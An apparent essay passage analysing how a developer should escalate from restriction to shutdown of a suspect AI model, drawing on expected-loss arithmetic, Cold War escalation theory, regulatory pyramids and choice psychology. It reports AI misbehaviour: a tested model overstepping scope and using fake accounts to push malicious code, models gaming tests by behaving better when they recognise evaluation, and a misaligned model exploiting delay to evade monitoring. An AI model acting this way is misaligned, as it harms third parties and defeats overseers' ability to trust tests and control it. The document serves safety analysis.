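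Even when a perfect inquiry is on the way, a developer that counts only a fifth of the harm doesn't restrict the model until suspicion reaches 41.7%, because it prefers to accept the risk for a month. It never uses the temporary stop.

### When the inquiry drags on

Few investigations finish on time. Suppose the costs and risks stay the same each month, and the answer comes only at the end. The range in which restriction is best shrinks quickly:

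| Length of inquiry | Restriction is best between | Withdrawal is best from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.6% and 34.7% | 70% |
| 3 months | 6.2% and 28.4% | 28.4% |
| 6 months | 9.7% and 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 8 months | Never | 11.8% |

If the inquiry takes eight months or more, restricting the model in the meantime is never the best choice, whatever the level of suspicion. The developer should either leave it in full use or withdraw it. If the inquiry takes three months or more, a temporary stop is never the best choice either, because at 30 a month it soon costs nearly as much as withdrawal.

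One reason the range shrinks is that the restriction removes a smaller share of the risk the longer it lasts. Over one month, it cuts the chance of a disaster from 20% to 8%, a reduction of 60%. Over ten months at these monthly rates, a dangerous model causes a disaster with a probability of 89% in full use and 57% under restriction, a reduction of only 37%. Over two years, the reduction is 13%. The one-shot calculation used a fixed fraction of harm removed, which is reasonable for a short restriction but far too generous for a permanent one.

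If the developer learns nothing during the restriction and its suspicion stays at 10%, nine months of restriction have an expected cost of 98, with 45 from the restriction itself and 53 from the risk of disaster. After ten months the total is 107. A developer that is going to restrict the model for ten months without learning anything would therefore do better to withdraw it on the first day.

It may never notice, however, because it decides one month at a time. At the start of each month, restricting the model for another month has an expected cost of about 13, while withdrawal costs 100. If the staff believe that the inquiry will finish by the end of the month, restriction is the right choice, and the same will be true next month if they still believe it. They could go on like this for two years, calculating correctly each time from a wrong forecast. Optimism about deadlines is enough to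 cause this kind of stalling, even without selfishness or a taste for compromise. To catch it, someone has to compare the forecasts with what happened, or set a time limit on the restriction at the start.

### What a quiet month shows

While the investigation continues, people at the company will also watch how the restricted model behaves, and they will probably worry less if nothing goes wrong. How much less they should worry depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause visible trouble in that time.

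Suppose a dangerous model in full use has a 50% chance each month of doing something staff would recognize as dangerous, and a safe model never does. If 100 of 1,000 suspect models are dangerous, a month of full use would expose 50 of them. The remaining 950 models would include the other 50 dangerous ones, so the probability that each of these 950 is dangerous would fall from 10% to 5.3%.

Under restriction, the model has fewer opportunities to do anything, dangerous or otherwise. If a dangerous model then has only a 10% chance of causing visible trouble in a month, 10 of the 100 dangerous models will do so, leaving 90 among the 990 quiet ones. The probability that a quiet model is dangerous falls only to 9.1%. Staff would need seven quiet months under restriction for the same reassurance as one quiet month in full use. A full shutdown gives no evidence of this sort.

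A quiet month under restriction is weaker evidence of safety than a quiet month in which the model was free to act. After two quiet months under restriction, someone who treated them as equal would put the probability that the model is dangerous at 2.7%, low enough to lift the restriction if the inquiry had a month left. The correct figure is 8.3%, which is high enough to keep the restriction. The mistake is more tempting when a restriction works well, because an effective restriction produces quiet months whether or not the model is dangerous.

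Evaluators use quiet periods as evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR would have been less confident in its conclusions if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This was reasonable because Opus 4.6 was on general release and had many chances to cause trouble. The same few weeks would have been much weaker evidence if only a handful of trusted customers had been using it. They are also weak evidence that a model wouldn't misbehave in rare circumstances, such as when helping to train its successor.

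### Models that recognize a test

A developer can keep the public version restricted and test an unrestricted copy in isolation. In principle, this would reveal what a dangerous model would do without hurting anybody. The test would provide evidence even if a month of ordinary use passed without trouble, provided that the model behaves in the test as it would outside.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, show some of the difficulties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. It used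 fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A test can do harm if the isolation is incomplete, and a short test can miss the problem. The problem did not appear in 34 of the 43 runs. If it was equally likely in each run, a tester who stopped after five would have had a 31% chance of never seeing it.

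Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A developer deciding whether to lift a restriction needs to know which it was. Good results are a reason to restore the model if training produced them, but they show little about how it will behave in ordinary use if it recognized the test.

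A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on whether it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence had almost no effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of the other environments peralice had built to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tried the added sentence in only one environment, and calls the results very tentative.

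In its audits, Anthropic measures whether a model recognizes a test by looking at signs inside the model as well as at what it writes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the internal signs linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A model that recognizes a test might simply mention it, be more careful, or hide something. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude allow it to notice a test but ask it to behave the same either way, and the 43% figure alone doesn't show how well it does so.

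An inquiry is much less useful if dangerous models sometimes pass it. In the one-month example, if one dangerous model in ten passes, returns to full use and eventually causes the disaster, permanent withdrawal becomes the best choice once the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 37%, compared with 70% for a perfect inquiry. If three in ten pass, the threshold falls to 23%. If all of them pass, the inquiry is useless and the restriction just adds 5 to the loss.

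Repeating the test may not help. If half of all dangerous models would recognize every test of a certain kind and behave well in it, passing any number of those tests cannot lower a 10% probability that the model is dangerous below about 5.3%. The developer would need different evidence, such as a study of the model's internal workings or records of what it did when it had no reason to suspect a test.

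METR has raised this concern repeatedly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, warned that a model could reason in misaligned ways without this being obvious from the evaluations. In the review of Opus 4.6 the following March, METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model's recognition of tests might weaken the evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests.

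METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

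Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic concedes part of the point in its *Risk Report*, which lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

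In the example's terms, Jurkovic and colleagues were reassured by the low chance that a dangerous model would cause a disaster, not by a low probability that the model was dangerous. That reassurance could disappear with the next, more capable model, even if nothing else had changed. If a dangerous model's monthly chance of causing a disaster rose from 20% to 40%, and from 8% to 16% under restriction, a developer with a perfect one-month inquiry should stop the model temporarily once the probability that it is dangerous reaches 17.4%, instead of 34.7%.

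Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone yet has the tools to settle the question. There are no established methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and when a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has just been trained to do well on them. If Cotra is right, the one-month inquiry is the best case, and a real inquiry is more likely to raise or lower the suspicion somewhat than to settle it.

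Such an inquiry can still be worthwhile because it can identify a dangerous model, even if it can't show that a model is safe. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, restricting it for a month and then holding an inquiry that three in ten dangerous models would pass has an expected loss of 47, about half that of withdrawing the model immediately. At 30%, the same plan has an expected loss of 131, and the developer should withdraw the model without waiting for the inquiry's result.

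## What do escalation ladders teach about moving from one step to the next?

So far, we have assumed that the developer chooses between steps by comparing expected losses, and that hardly anyone else reacts to its choice. In practice, regulators, rival companies and perhaps the model itself will notice each step and may change what they do. Much of the theory about such reactions comes from Cold War strategists, who studied how increasingly severe steps could influence an opponent.

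### Kahn's ladder

The best-known sequence is by Herman Kahn, an American physicist who became a nuclear strategist. Kahn's book *On Escalation* (1965) divides the route from a diplomatic quarrel to nuclear catastrophe into 44 rungs. On the lowest, as The Harvard Crimson (1965) explained in a review, neither side takes the other's demands seriously. On the highest, a country fires its whole arsenal. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next:

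| Group | Rungs | Example | Threshold crossed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Solemn declarations | None |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force | Starting a real crisis |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war | Nuclear war becomes thinkable |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Small nuclear attack as a warning | Unmistakably deliberate nuclear use |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Nuclear explosion on an empty mountain top | Attacking the enemy's homeland |
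| Military central wars | 32–38 | Gradual destruction of the enemy's missiles | All-out war between the superpowers |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Destroying cities in turn | Targeting cities |

In passages collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn describes the escalation ladder as a list of options, and he didn't expect a crisis to pass through every rung. He stresses that many paths lead from a small crisis to all-out war, none of them inevitable. Either side can usually win by doing more, provided the other doesn't match it. Each side holds back mainly because it fears how the other will react, and less because of the drawbacks of the step itself. Each rung is therefore a move in a negotiation. Even unused rungs can affect the outcome, because both sides know they are there.

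This depends on the opponent understanding the message. The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that the ladder is "too neat", and fellow historian Beatrice Heuser doubted that Cold War governments could count on each other to read their signals correctly. Kahn acknowledged this problem and drew up a Soviet ladder that differed from the American one.

The biggest difference between Kahn's ladder and a graded response to a suspect AI is the top step. On Kahn's ladder that step is catastrophe, so a war that stops at rung 12 has gone better than it might have. A graded response ends in full shutdown, which prevents the catastrophe. Anything that discourages people from climbing is therefore useful in Kahn's case but could make a developer stall before reaching shutdown.

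### Why clear lines hold

Clear limits discourage escalation. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that wars often stay within limits nobody has negotiated because enemies who can hardly talk to each other need limits that both will recognize without discussion. In the Korean War, for example, the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons, and the other side left American bases in Japan alone. "No gas" is a clear limit, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Similarly, a country that allows itself ten nuclear weapons has no obvious reason to refuse an eleventh.

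Such lines influence behavior because of what people expect to happen when they are crossed. If everyone believes that a war becomes far more dangerous after the first nuclear explosion, everyone will hesitate to cause one, whether or not the belief is well founded. But if an explosion does happen, the same belief makes rapid escalation more likely.

A committee overseeing a suspect AI can communicate freely, but it still needs limits that will last. A complete ban on web access is easy to maintain. If the committee approves 100 websites instead, staff will soon ask for a few more, and the restriction may loosen gradually as the committee grants requests that each seem reasonable. A clear line prevents the committee from relaxing a restriction without noticing.

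The clearest line in a graded response is between some use of the AI and none. Lowering a limit from 1,000 requests an hour to 500 looks like a continuation of the same policy, whereas customers and journalists would notice a full shutdown at once and might take it as an admission that the AI is dangerous. The committee could therefore move easily from one partial step to the next but stall before full shutdown, even if the last partial step and full shutdown differed little in cost.

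Schelling and Kahn both thought a line such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons weakens once someone has crossed it. Kahn expected two or three uses of nuclear weapons to make later uses much easier, and wanted governments to preserve whatever thresholds they had. Schelling pointed out that a government wanting the freedom to use nuclear weapons would have had good reason to use them in Korea, even without a military need, to make later uses seem normal.

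A developer should want shutdown to seem normal. It could turn its models off for an hour every few months, at little cost, so that staff and customers get used to it. This would only partly prepare them, since everyone would know the models were coming back.

A threshold can also encourage behaviour that stops just short of it. The research organization RAND says that Russia, China and Iran have taken hostile steps just below the level at which the United States would fight, and have tried to raise that level. A published trigger for shutting down an AI could have a similar effect on a team that wants to keep the AI running. If the trigger is five serious incidents, the team has a reason to classify the fifth as minor.

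### The bombing of North Vietnam

The most famous attempt to apply pressure in small steps was Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to the autumn of 1968. North Vietnam was supporting an insurgency that had brought South Vietnam's government close to collapse. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to stop that support without bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war.

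According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), American planners expected the threat of further bombing to influence North Vietnam more than the early bombs would. Aircraft would start in the south of North Vietnam and move slowly towards the industry around Hanoi and Haiphong. The planners expected North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, to give up the insurgency to save the factories before the bombing reached them. Meanwhile, President Johnson could increase or reduce the bombing depending on how Moscow and Beijing reacted. The first American strike hit a single ammunition depot and was the only one that week. Much of the planners' confidence came from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union had retreated under threat.

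Military leaders objected from the start. *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968* (Kort, 2017) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed hitting 94 targets in 13 weeks. Johnson refused, and later ordered seven major pauses in the bombing and several smaller ones, hoping to encourage negotiations.

North Vietnam used the time to prepare. It spread out its oil supplies, increased its anti-aircraft guns from about 1,400 in late 1964 to more than 8,000 four years later, and added 200 missile sites. American officials knew in April 1965 that the first missile sites were under construction, but did not allow attacks on them until July. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, had argued that leaving the sites alone would signal to North Vietnam not to use the missiles. North Vietnam soon fired them at American aircraft.

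Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese colonel, said in 1995 that concentrated bombing would have hurt, but the slow increase "didn't worry us" because there was plenty of time to prepare other routes. He had broken with the Communist government by then and was speaking 30 years after the events, but the growth of the air defences supports his account.

Historians agree that Rolling Thunder failed but disagree about why. Kort sides with those who blame the restrictions and the slow pace. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* argues that faster bombing would probably have failed too. Communist forces in the South fought so rarely that they needed only 34 tons of supplies a day from outside, enough to fill seven trucks. In 1967, American analysts estimated that even with unrestricted bombing and mined harbours, North Vietnam could import 7,200 tons a day, more than the 5,700 tons it was then importing. Kort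 replies that the forces in the South needed so little only until large North Vietnamese units with heavy weapons moved there.

The heavy bombing of December 1972, which some air commanders cited as proof of what a sudden blow could achieve, took place under different conditions from Johnson's bombing. President Nixon wanted much less than Johnson had, mainly a way out of the war and the return of American prisoners, and the enemy was by then fighting a more conventional war that depended more on supplies.

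There is good evidence that gradual pressure gave North Vietnam time to adapt, but much weaker evidence that rapid pressure would have won. Rolling Thunder was also not a pure test of the theory of signals. War on the Rocks notes that critics blamed Schelling for the slow escalation, partly because McNaughton was his protégé, but it concludes that the bombing was limited mainly to avoid hostile reactions abroad. The historian Edward Marolda similarly told Stars and Stripes that fear of a world war limited the pressure. An opponent who suspects such a limit has less reason to give in at the lower steps.

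The Joint Chiefs' conduct may be more relevant to an AI company than the bombing. In November 1964, their chairman told the defense secretary that most of them thought the United States should either take stronger action or withdraw. Yet when the gradual campaign began, they went along with it, hoping it would turn into the one they wanted. Kort cites the historian H. R. McMaster's judgment that this amounted to tacit approval. Safety staff who want a full shutdown could make the same mistake if they accept a restriction as a first step toward something stronger, while the executives who approve it intend to go no further.

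### Mild steps with a severe one behind them

Regulators use steps of increasing severity against companies more often than governments use them against enemies. In the standard account, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite drew enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. The steps above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up if the company refuses to cooperate and comes back down if it reforms.

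Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when a company knows that the regulator could close it down. They also thought that if closure is the only sanction, companies will ignore the threat, because they know that politicians and courts will rarely allow something so drastic. Intermediate penalties give companies reason to believe that they will be punished for resisting, and a regulator that has already tried everything else can more easily defend closing a business.

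In the earlier calculation of expected losses, a useful partial step always raised the shutdown threshold. Ayres and Braithwaite's argument implies that partial steps could also make shutdown easier to carry out, by showing that milder measures have failed.

Whether the early steps of an escalation ladder prompt action depends on how reliably each step leads to the next. Suppose an AI developer could correct a safety fault at a cost of 20, and a suspension would cost it 100. The regulator issues a warning, and the developer thinks ignoring it carries a 10% chance of suspension. The expected cost of ignoring the warning is then only 10, so the developer does nothing. If the chance were 50%, the expected cost would be 50, and the developer would correct the fault immediately.

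Now the regulator adds two steps between the warning and suspension, each costing the developer 5. Each time the developer ignores a step, the regulator is equally likely to move to the next one or drop the case. The developer would still correct the fault at the last step before suspension, because correcting it costs 20 and ignoring that step has an expected cost of 50. But ignoring the first warning now has an expected cost of only about 9, because the regulator will probably drop the case before reaching the last step. The developer therefore waits, and corrects the fault in only a quarter of cases.

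Extra steps help if they raise the chance of suspension from 10% to a level the developer takes seriously, but they do damage if they only give the regulator more points at which to stop. With these costs, the developer corrects the fault at the first warning only if it expects the regulator to move to the next step at least 80% of the time. Rules can make that move more likely by requiring the regulator to act, as some banking rules do when a bank's capital falls too low.

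Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes a gentler version of the same pattern in communities that had managed shared irrigation water, forests or pastures for generations. Her examples include villages in Switzerland and Japan and farmers in Spain. Graduated sanctions were one of eight features common to the lasting arrangements. First-time rule-breakers usually paid very little, while repeated or serious violations brought much heavier penalties, up to banishment in some Japanese villages.

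A small fine could work because most members were willing to obey the rules as long as others did. It reminded the offender that people were watching and reassured everyone else that cheats got caught. It did this without turning a farmer who took extra water in a desperate week against the system. This works only if offences are visible and each does limited damage. A mild response is therefore reasonable for a village's first theft of water, but not for the first AI disaster.

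### Do the pyramids work?

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested Ayres and Braithwaite's theory in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using survey data from large Australian businesses that had dealt with the country's competition regulator. They distinguished two possible meanings of "responsive". One was tit for tat, in which the regulator gets tougher with companies that resist and eases off when they cooperate. The other was restorative justice, in which the regulator treats companies fairly and tries to get them to repair the harm.

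The survey found little sign that the regulator practised tit for tat. Where it did, there was some evidence of a small improvement in companies' behaviour, but not in their attitudes. Restorative treatment was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour. The companies were reporting on their own conduct, and a survey can't easily separate the effect of the regulator's approach from differences between the companies it dealt with. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a regulator with an enforcement pyramid will move up it step by step.

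Parker had already suggested why it might not, in *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), which drew on interviews about the same regulator's campaign against price-fixing. If businesses and politicians don't regard an offence as seriously wrong, a regulator that punishes it severely risks a political backlash, but mild punishment fails to change behaviour. A regulator that suspended a popular AI because of worrying test results could expect a similar backlash, because most of the people affected would have seen nothing go wrong.

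Companies may also misread the steps. In a Dutch study of food and product safety inspections, Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk (2009) found that companies experienced enforcement as more coercive than the inspectors intended. Inspectors also differed in how they handled similar cases.

The strongest evidence for severe sanctions comes from pollution records, which are more reliable than companies' descriptions of themselves. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Almost all the effect came from the regulator's reputation, since mills that had not been fined also improved. Sanctions without a fine, such as warning notices, had no detectable effect.

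Their result supports Ayres and Braithwaite's emphasis on a credible threat, and suggests that one visible, serious penalty can influence many companies. It gives less support to the mild steps. A fine is far from the top of the pyramid, and no comparable study shows what happens when a regulator shuts down a company's main product.

### Who is supposed to respond?

Escalation theory can be useful for AI only if the steps change somebody's behaviour. When a regulator or the government takes the steps, that somebody is most plausibly the developer, who can understand a warning, estimate the cost of suspension and correct a fault. The American government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a government can take a leading model away from every customer, although the reason was not misalignment. Developers who believe a regulator would do this to a suspect model have more reason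 to cooperate with requests for logs, outside testing or tighter monitoring.

But the pyramid responds to how a company behaves, whereas the danger comes from the model. A developer could answer every question honestly, correct every fault it finds and still have a model that is likely to cause a disaster. A regulator following the pyramid strictly would stay at the bottom because the developer was cooperating. An obstructive developer, meanwhile, might have a safe model. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made a related objection in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), that when the risk is potentially catastrophic, climbing step by step may be the wrong approach and the regulator may have to start near the top. The regulator therefore needs to choose its step by how dangerous the model is, and penalize obstruction separately.

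When a developer restricts its own model, there may be no outside regulator to threaten it. The same executives choose the steps and bear the consequences. The pyramid could still have some effect if a safety team has real authority over other teams. For example, the safety team could say that the model will go offline on Friday unless the engineers have fixed the monitoring. If the chief executive routinely overrules such decisions, the engineers will learn to ignore the deadlines, much as companies ignore a regulator that never uses its strongest powers.

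Rival companies are less likely to respond in a helpful way, because a developer's shutdown gives them a chance to win customers and doesn't threaten them. A developer might offer to keep its model offline as long as others restrict theirs, which would be closer to the bargaining that Schelling described. His reasoning suggests that the companies should agree on simple limits, such as not using a certain kind of model at all, because they could argue endlessly about whether each other's monitoring was strict enough. But while a rival can easily see that a model is unavailable to customers, it can't easily see whether the developer's own staff are still using it, so any agreement that covered internal use would need inspectors.

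The theory fits the suspect model itself least well. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling separates threats, which work by influencing what an opponent chooses, from plain force, which can disarm or confine an opponent whatever it wants. Taking away a model's web access is plain force, because it succeeds if it blocks harmful actions, whether or not the model understands why. Ayres and Braithwaite likewise put measures that make further offending impossible at the top of their pyramid, for companies that neither persuasion nor penalties can influence.

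Starting with a mild step to give a model a chance to behave better is pointless if threats don't influence it. The good reasons to start there are that the evidence is weak, the step has few downsides and the developer expects to learn something. The developer should expect the mild step to contain the danger only as well as its controls work, because the prospect of shutdown won't change the model's behavior.

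Some models may change their behaviour if they expect to be restricted, but good behaviour under threat would be hard to interpret. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut far less often when the prompt said the task was a test. If a model behaved well only to avoid restriction or shutdown, the developer would learn little about what it would do once it thought nobody could stop it.

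A gradual response might also give a misaligned model time to prepare, as the slow escalation of bombing gave North Vietnam time to build its defences. To use that time, the model would have to notice the restrictions and act on them across many tasks. It could do little with an extra month if it started every task afresh and couldn't leave messages for its other copies, but much more if it had lasting memory or access to the code that monitors it. For a model with either of these, it may be safer to reverse the usual order, starting with a short full shutdown and restoring access in stages as the evidence improves.

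The developer should also be ready to skip steps if a model tries to work around a restriction. The attempt is evidence that the model is dangerous and that the restriction removes less of the harm than the developer had assumed. In the one-shot example, restriction was the right choice at a 15% probability of danger. If it removed only 20% of the harm instead of 60%, full shutdown would be the right choice even at 15%, and the attempt raises that probability further. Adding another mild restriction would repeat the mistake of assuming that the controls work.

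## Do people settle for a half-measure when one is offered?

A committee's decision about a suspect AI may depend on which options are on its list, as well as on what each option would achieve. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied this kind of effect since the 1980s, mostly by asking students to choose between products.

### Why the middle option looks attractive

In the best-known experiment, Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, asked 106 people to choose between two Minolta cameras, priced at $169.99 and $239.99. They split evenly. Another 115 people could also choose a third camera at $469.99. Of these, 57% chose the middle camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The new camera took buyers from the cheapest one, even though the middle one was closer to it in price. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the share who chose the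 $239.99 model rose from 50% to 72%.

Researchers call this the compromise effect. An option becomes more popular relative to a rival when it is the middle option. Simonson and Tversky attribute this to people giving more weight to disadvantages than to advantages of the same size. The middle camera has only small disadvantages compared with either of the others, whereas the cheapest has much lower quality than the best, which costs much more.

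The effect can occur even when the extra option isn't for sale. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked students to choose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. When the list also showed a safer 10-hour battery that was unavailable, 66% chose the 12-hour one. When the same two batteries were listed with an unavailable, riskier 16-hour battery instead, 40% did. Across five types of product and 372 students, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle.

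If an AI developer's list of responses runs from doing nothing to a temporary full shutdown, the partial steps are in the middle. Adding permanent deletion as the most severe option might make a temporary shutdown look more moderate, even if nobody seriously wants to delete the model. Adding more steps near the severe end might have the same effect. In the nine studies of *Seemingly More Extreme*, which had 9,671 participants, people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. This happened because a larger set is more likely to have several options near each end, which makes each of them look less extreme.

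The compromise effect is well established, but its size is uncertain. According to *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016), which pooled 142 experimental observations, people choose middle options more often, but differences in method can change the strength of the effect by up to three times its average. *Where are the context effects?* pooled 23 papers and found that a middle option reliably gains on a particular rival but only weakly increases its total share. In the camera study, for example, the $239.99 camera gained 22 points relative to the cheapest one, but its total share rose by only 7.

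A safety committee also has to answer to other people, which might make compromise more tempting. Simonson told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices. These students showed a stronger compromise effect in a pilot with 147 people, but in the main experiment the difference averaged only 2.6 points and could easily have been due to chance. Another 100 students expected classmates to criticize someone less for choosing the middle option, but didn't think that choice would be easier to justify. Some called people who habitually choose the middle option "wishy washy". An executive who mainly wants to avoid blame may therefore prefer a partial step, but the evidence that scrutiny strengthens this preference is mixed.

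### When the middle option is the new one

The camera study added an extreme option, whereas a graded response adds middle options to a choice between doing nothing and full shutdown. Simonson and Tversky also tested adding a middle option, and those results are more encouraging for partial steps. People split 51% to 49% between a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one. When a $64.99 player was added, 48% chose it. The cheapest player's share fell to 9%, but the most expensive one's fell only to 43%. In a similar test with dental insurance, adding a middle plan raised the most generous plan's share from 43% to between 45% and 55%.

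The result depended on how good a bargain the middle option was. The share of people choosing the best of three pairs of binoculars fell from 55% to 35% when the middle pair cost $28, but rose to 71% when the same pair cost $36.

Simonson and Tversky suggest that shoppers see quality as the purpose of a purchase and price as the means, so they especially dislike choosing the lowest-quality option of three. A committee that sees safety as its purpose might similarly abandon "do nothing" once a partial step is available, leaving support for shutdown almost intact. But if it sees its purpose as keeping the product available, the same bias would reduce support for shutdown.

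Experiments with mock jurors come closer to the decision about an AI, because jurors also have to act on uncertain evidence. In 1970 a jury in Michigan tried Ronald August, a white policeman who had shot a young black man during the Detroit riots. The judge allowed only two verdicts, innocent or guilty of first-degree murder, and the jury acquitted August. The psychologist Neil Vidmar then ran a simulation based on the trial. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim and Decisions of Simulated Jurors* (Kaplan and Simon, 1972) reports that with only those two verdicts available, 54% of Vidmar's mock jurors acquitted and 46% convicted. When jurors could also choose manslaughter or second-degree murder, only 8% acquitted and 8% convicted of first-degree murder.

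These figures show both effects of a graded response. Offering milder verdicts led many people who would otherwise have acquitted to convict, and led many others to choose a milder verdict instead of the most severe one.

Kaplan and Simon ran their own experiment with 307 white students, using a story about a driver who had killed someone. They also varied the strength of the evidence. For example, the strongest version described a drunk driver who ran a red light. The table compares the jurors who had only the two extreme verdicts with those who had all four:

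| Evidence | Two verdicts: acquitted | Two verdicts: first-degree murder | Four verdicts: acquitted | Four verdicts: a middle verdict | Four verdicts: first-degree murder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Mixed | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 of 22 | 14 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Moderate | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 9 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Weak | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

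The groups are small, but the pattern is clear. When the evidence was strong, the middle verdicts nearly eliminated both acquittals and first-degree convictions.

This would not necessarily be bad for an AI. In the earlier one-shot example, at a 30% probability of danger, the expected loss was 300 from doing nothing, 130 from a partial step and 100 from full shutdown. If committees chose as these jurors did on strong evidence, their average loss would be about 186 with only the two extreme options and 139 with partial steps as well. With partial steps available, almost no committee would shut the AI down, but the average loss would still fall because almost none would leave it alone, which is a much worse mistake than taking a partial step. Even if every committee settled for the partial step, the average loss would be lower as long as more than 15% of them would otherwise have done nothing.

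The jury results show substitution, but can't show whether it was a mistake. Few people would call even a drunk driver a first-degree murderer, so manslaughter may have been the best verdict. To identify a bias, an experiment must hold the merits of the options constant. Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996) did this in five experiments in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, and found that people judged the same option more favourably when it was intermediate than when it was extreme.

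Most of this research concerns individuals, whereas a committee would discuss the decision. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* tested group decisions with 64 mock juries, which had 969 members in total. Some juries could choose only guilty or not guilty, while others could also return Scotland's "not proven" verdict, which also acquits the defendant. The results suggest that removing "not proven" might incline more jurors towards guilty, but the researchers could not estimate the size of the effect in real trials.

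### How anchoring differs

Anchoring is the tendency for a first number or proposal to pull later judgments towards it. *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) discusses an experiment by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich in which judges decided how much to award a badly injured person. Some judges first ruled on a groundless request to dismiss the case, which implied that the injuries were worth no more than $75,000. These judges awarded about 30% less than the others.

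The compromise effect depends on where an option lies among the alternatives, while anchoring depends on what people considered first. Suppose an engineer opens a meeting by proposing to cut an AI's usage by 10%. Anchoring could then make a 50% cut seem drastic to the committee. Hearing the case for shutdown first might correct this, but it would not reduce the compromise effect, because restriction would still be the middle option.

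Studies of policy decisions offer more evidence of anchoring than of the compromise effect. Across several experiments, *Anchoring Political Preferences* found that arbitrary numbers had no effect on people's policy preferences, but numbers clearly related to the proposal had strong effects. In *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs* (2025), giving German voters a figure for government spending in one area changed their estimates for other areas and, to some extent, the policies they preferred. Experience doesn't prevent anchoring, since *Designing to Debias* found it among 1,221 public managers and employees in Britain. A simple prompt to consider the opposite view reduced it.

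None of these experiments tested whether a partial step anchors a later decision about shutdown. It plausibly could, because the current restriction is a relevant starting point for the next decision.

### A nudge instead of a tax

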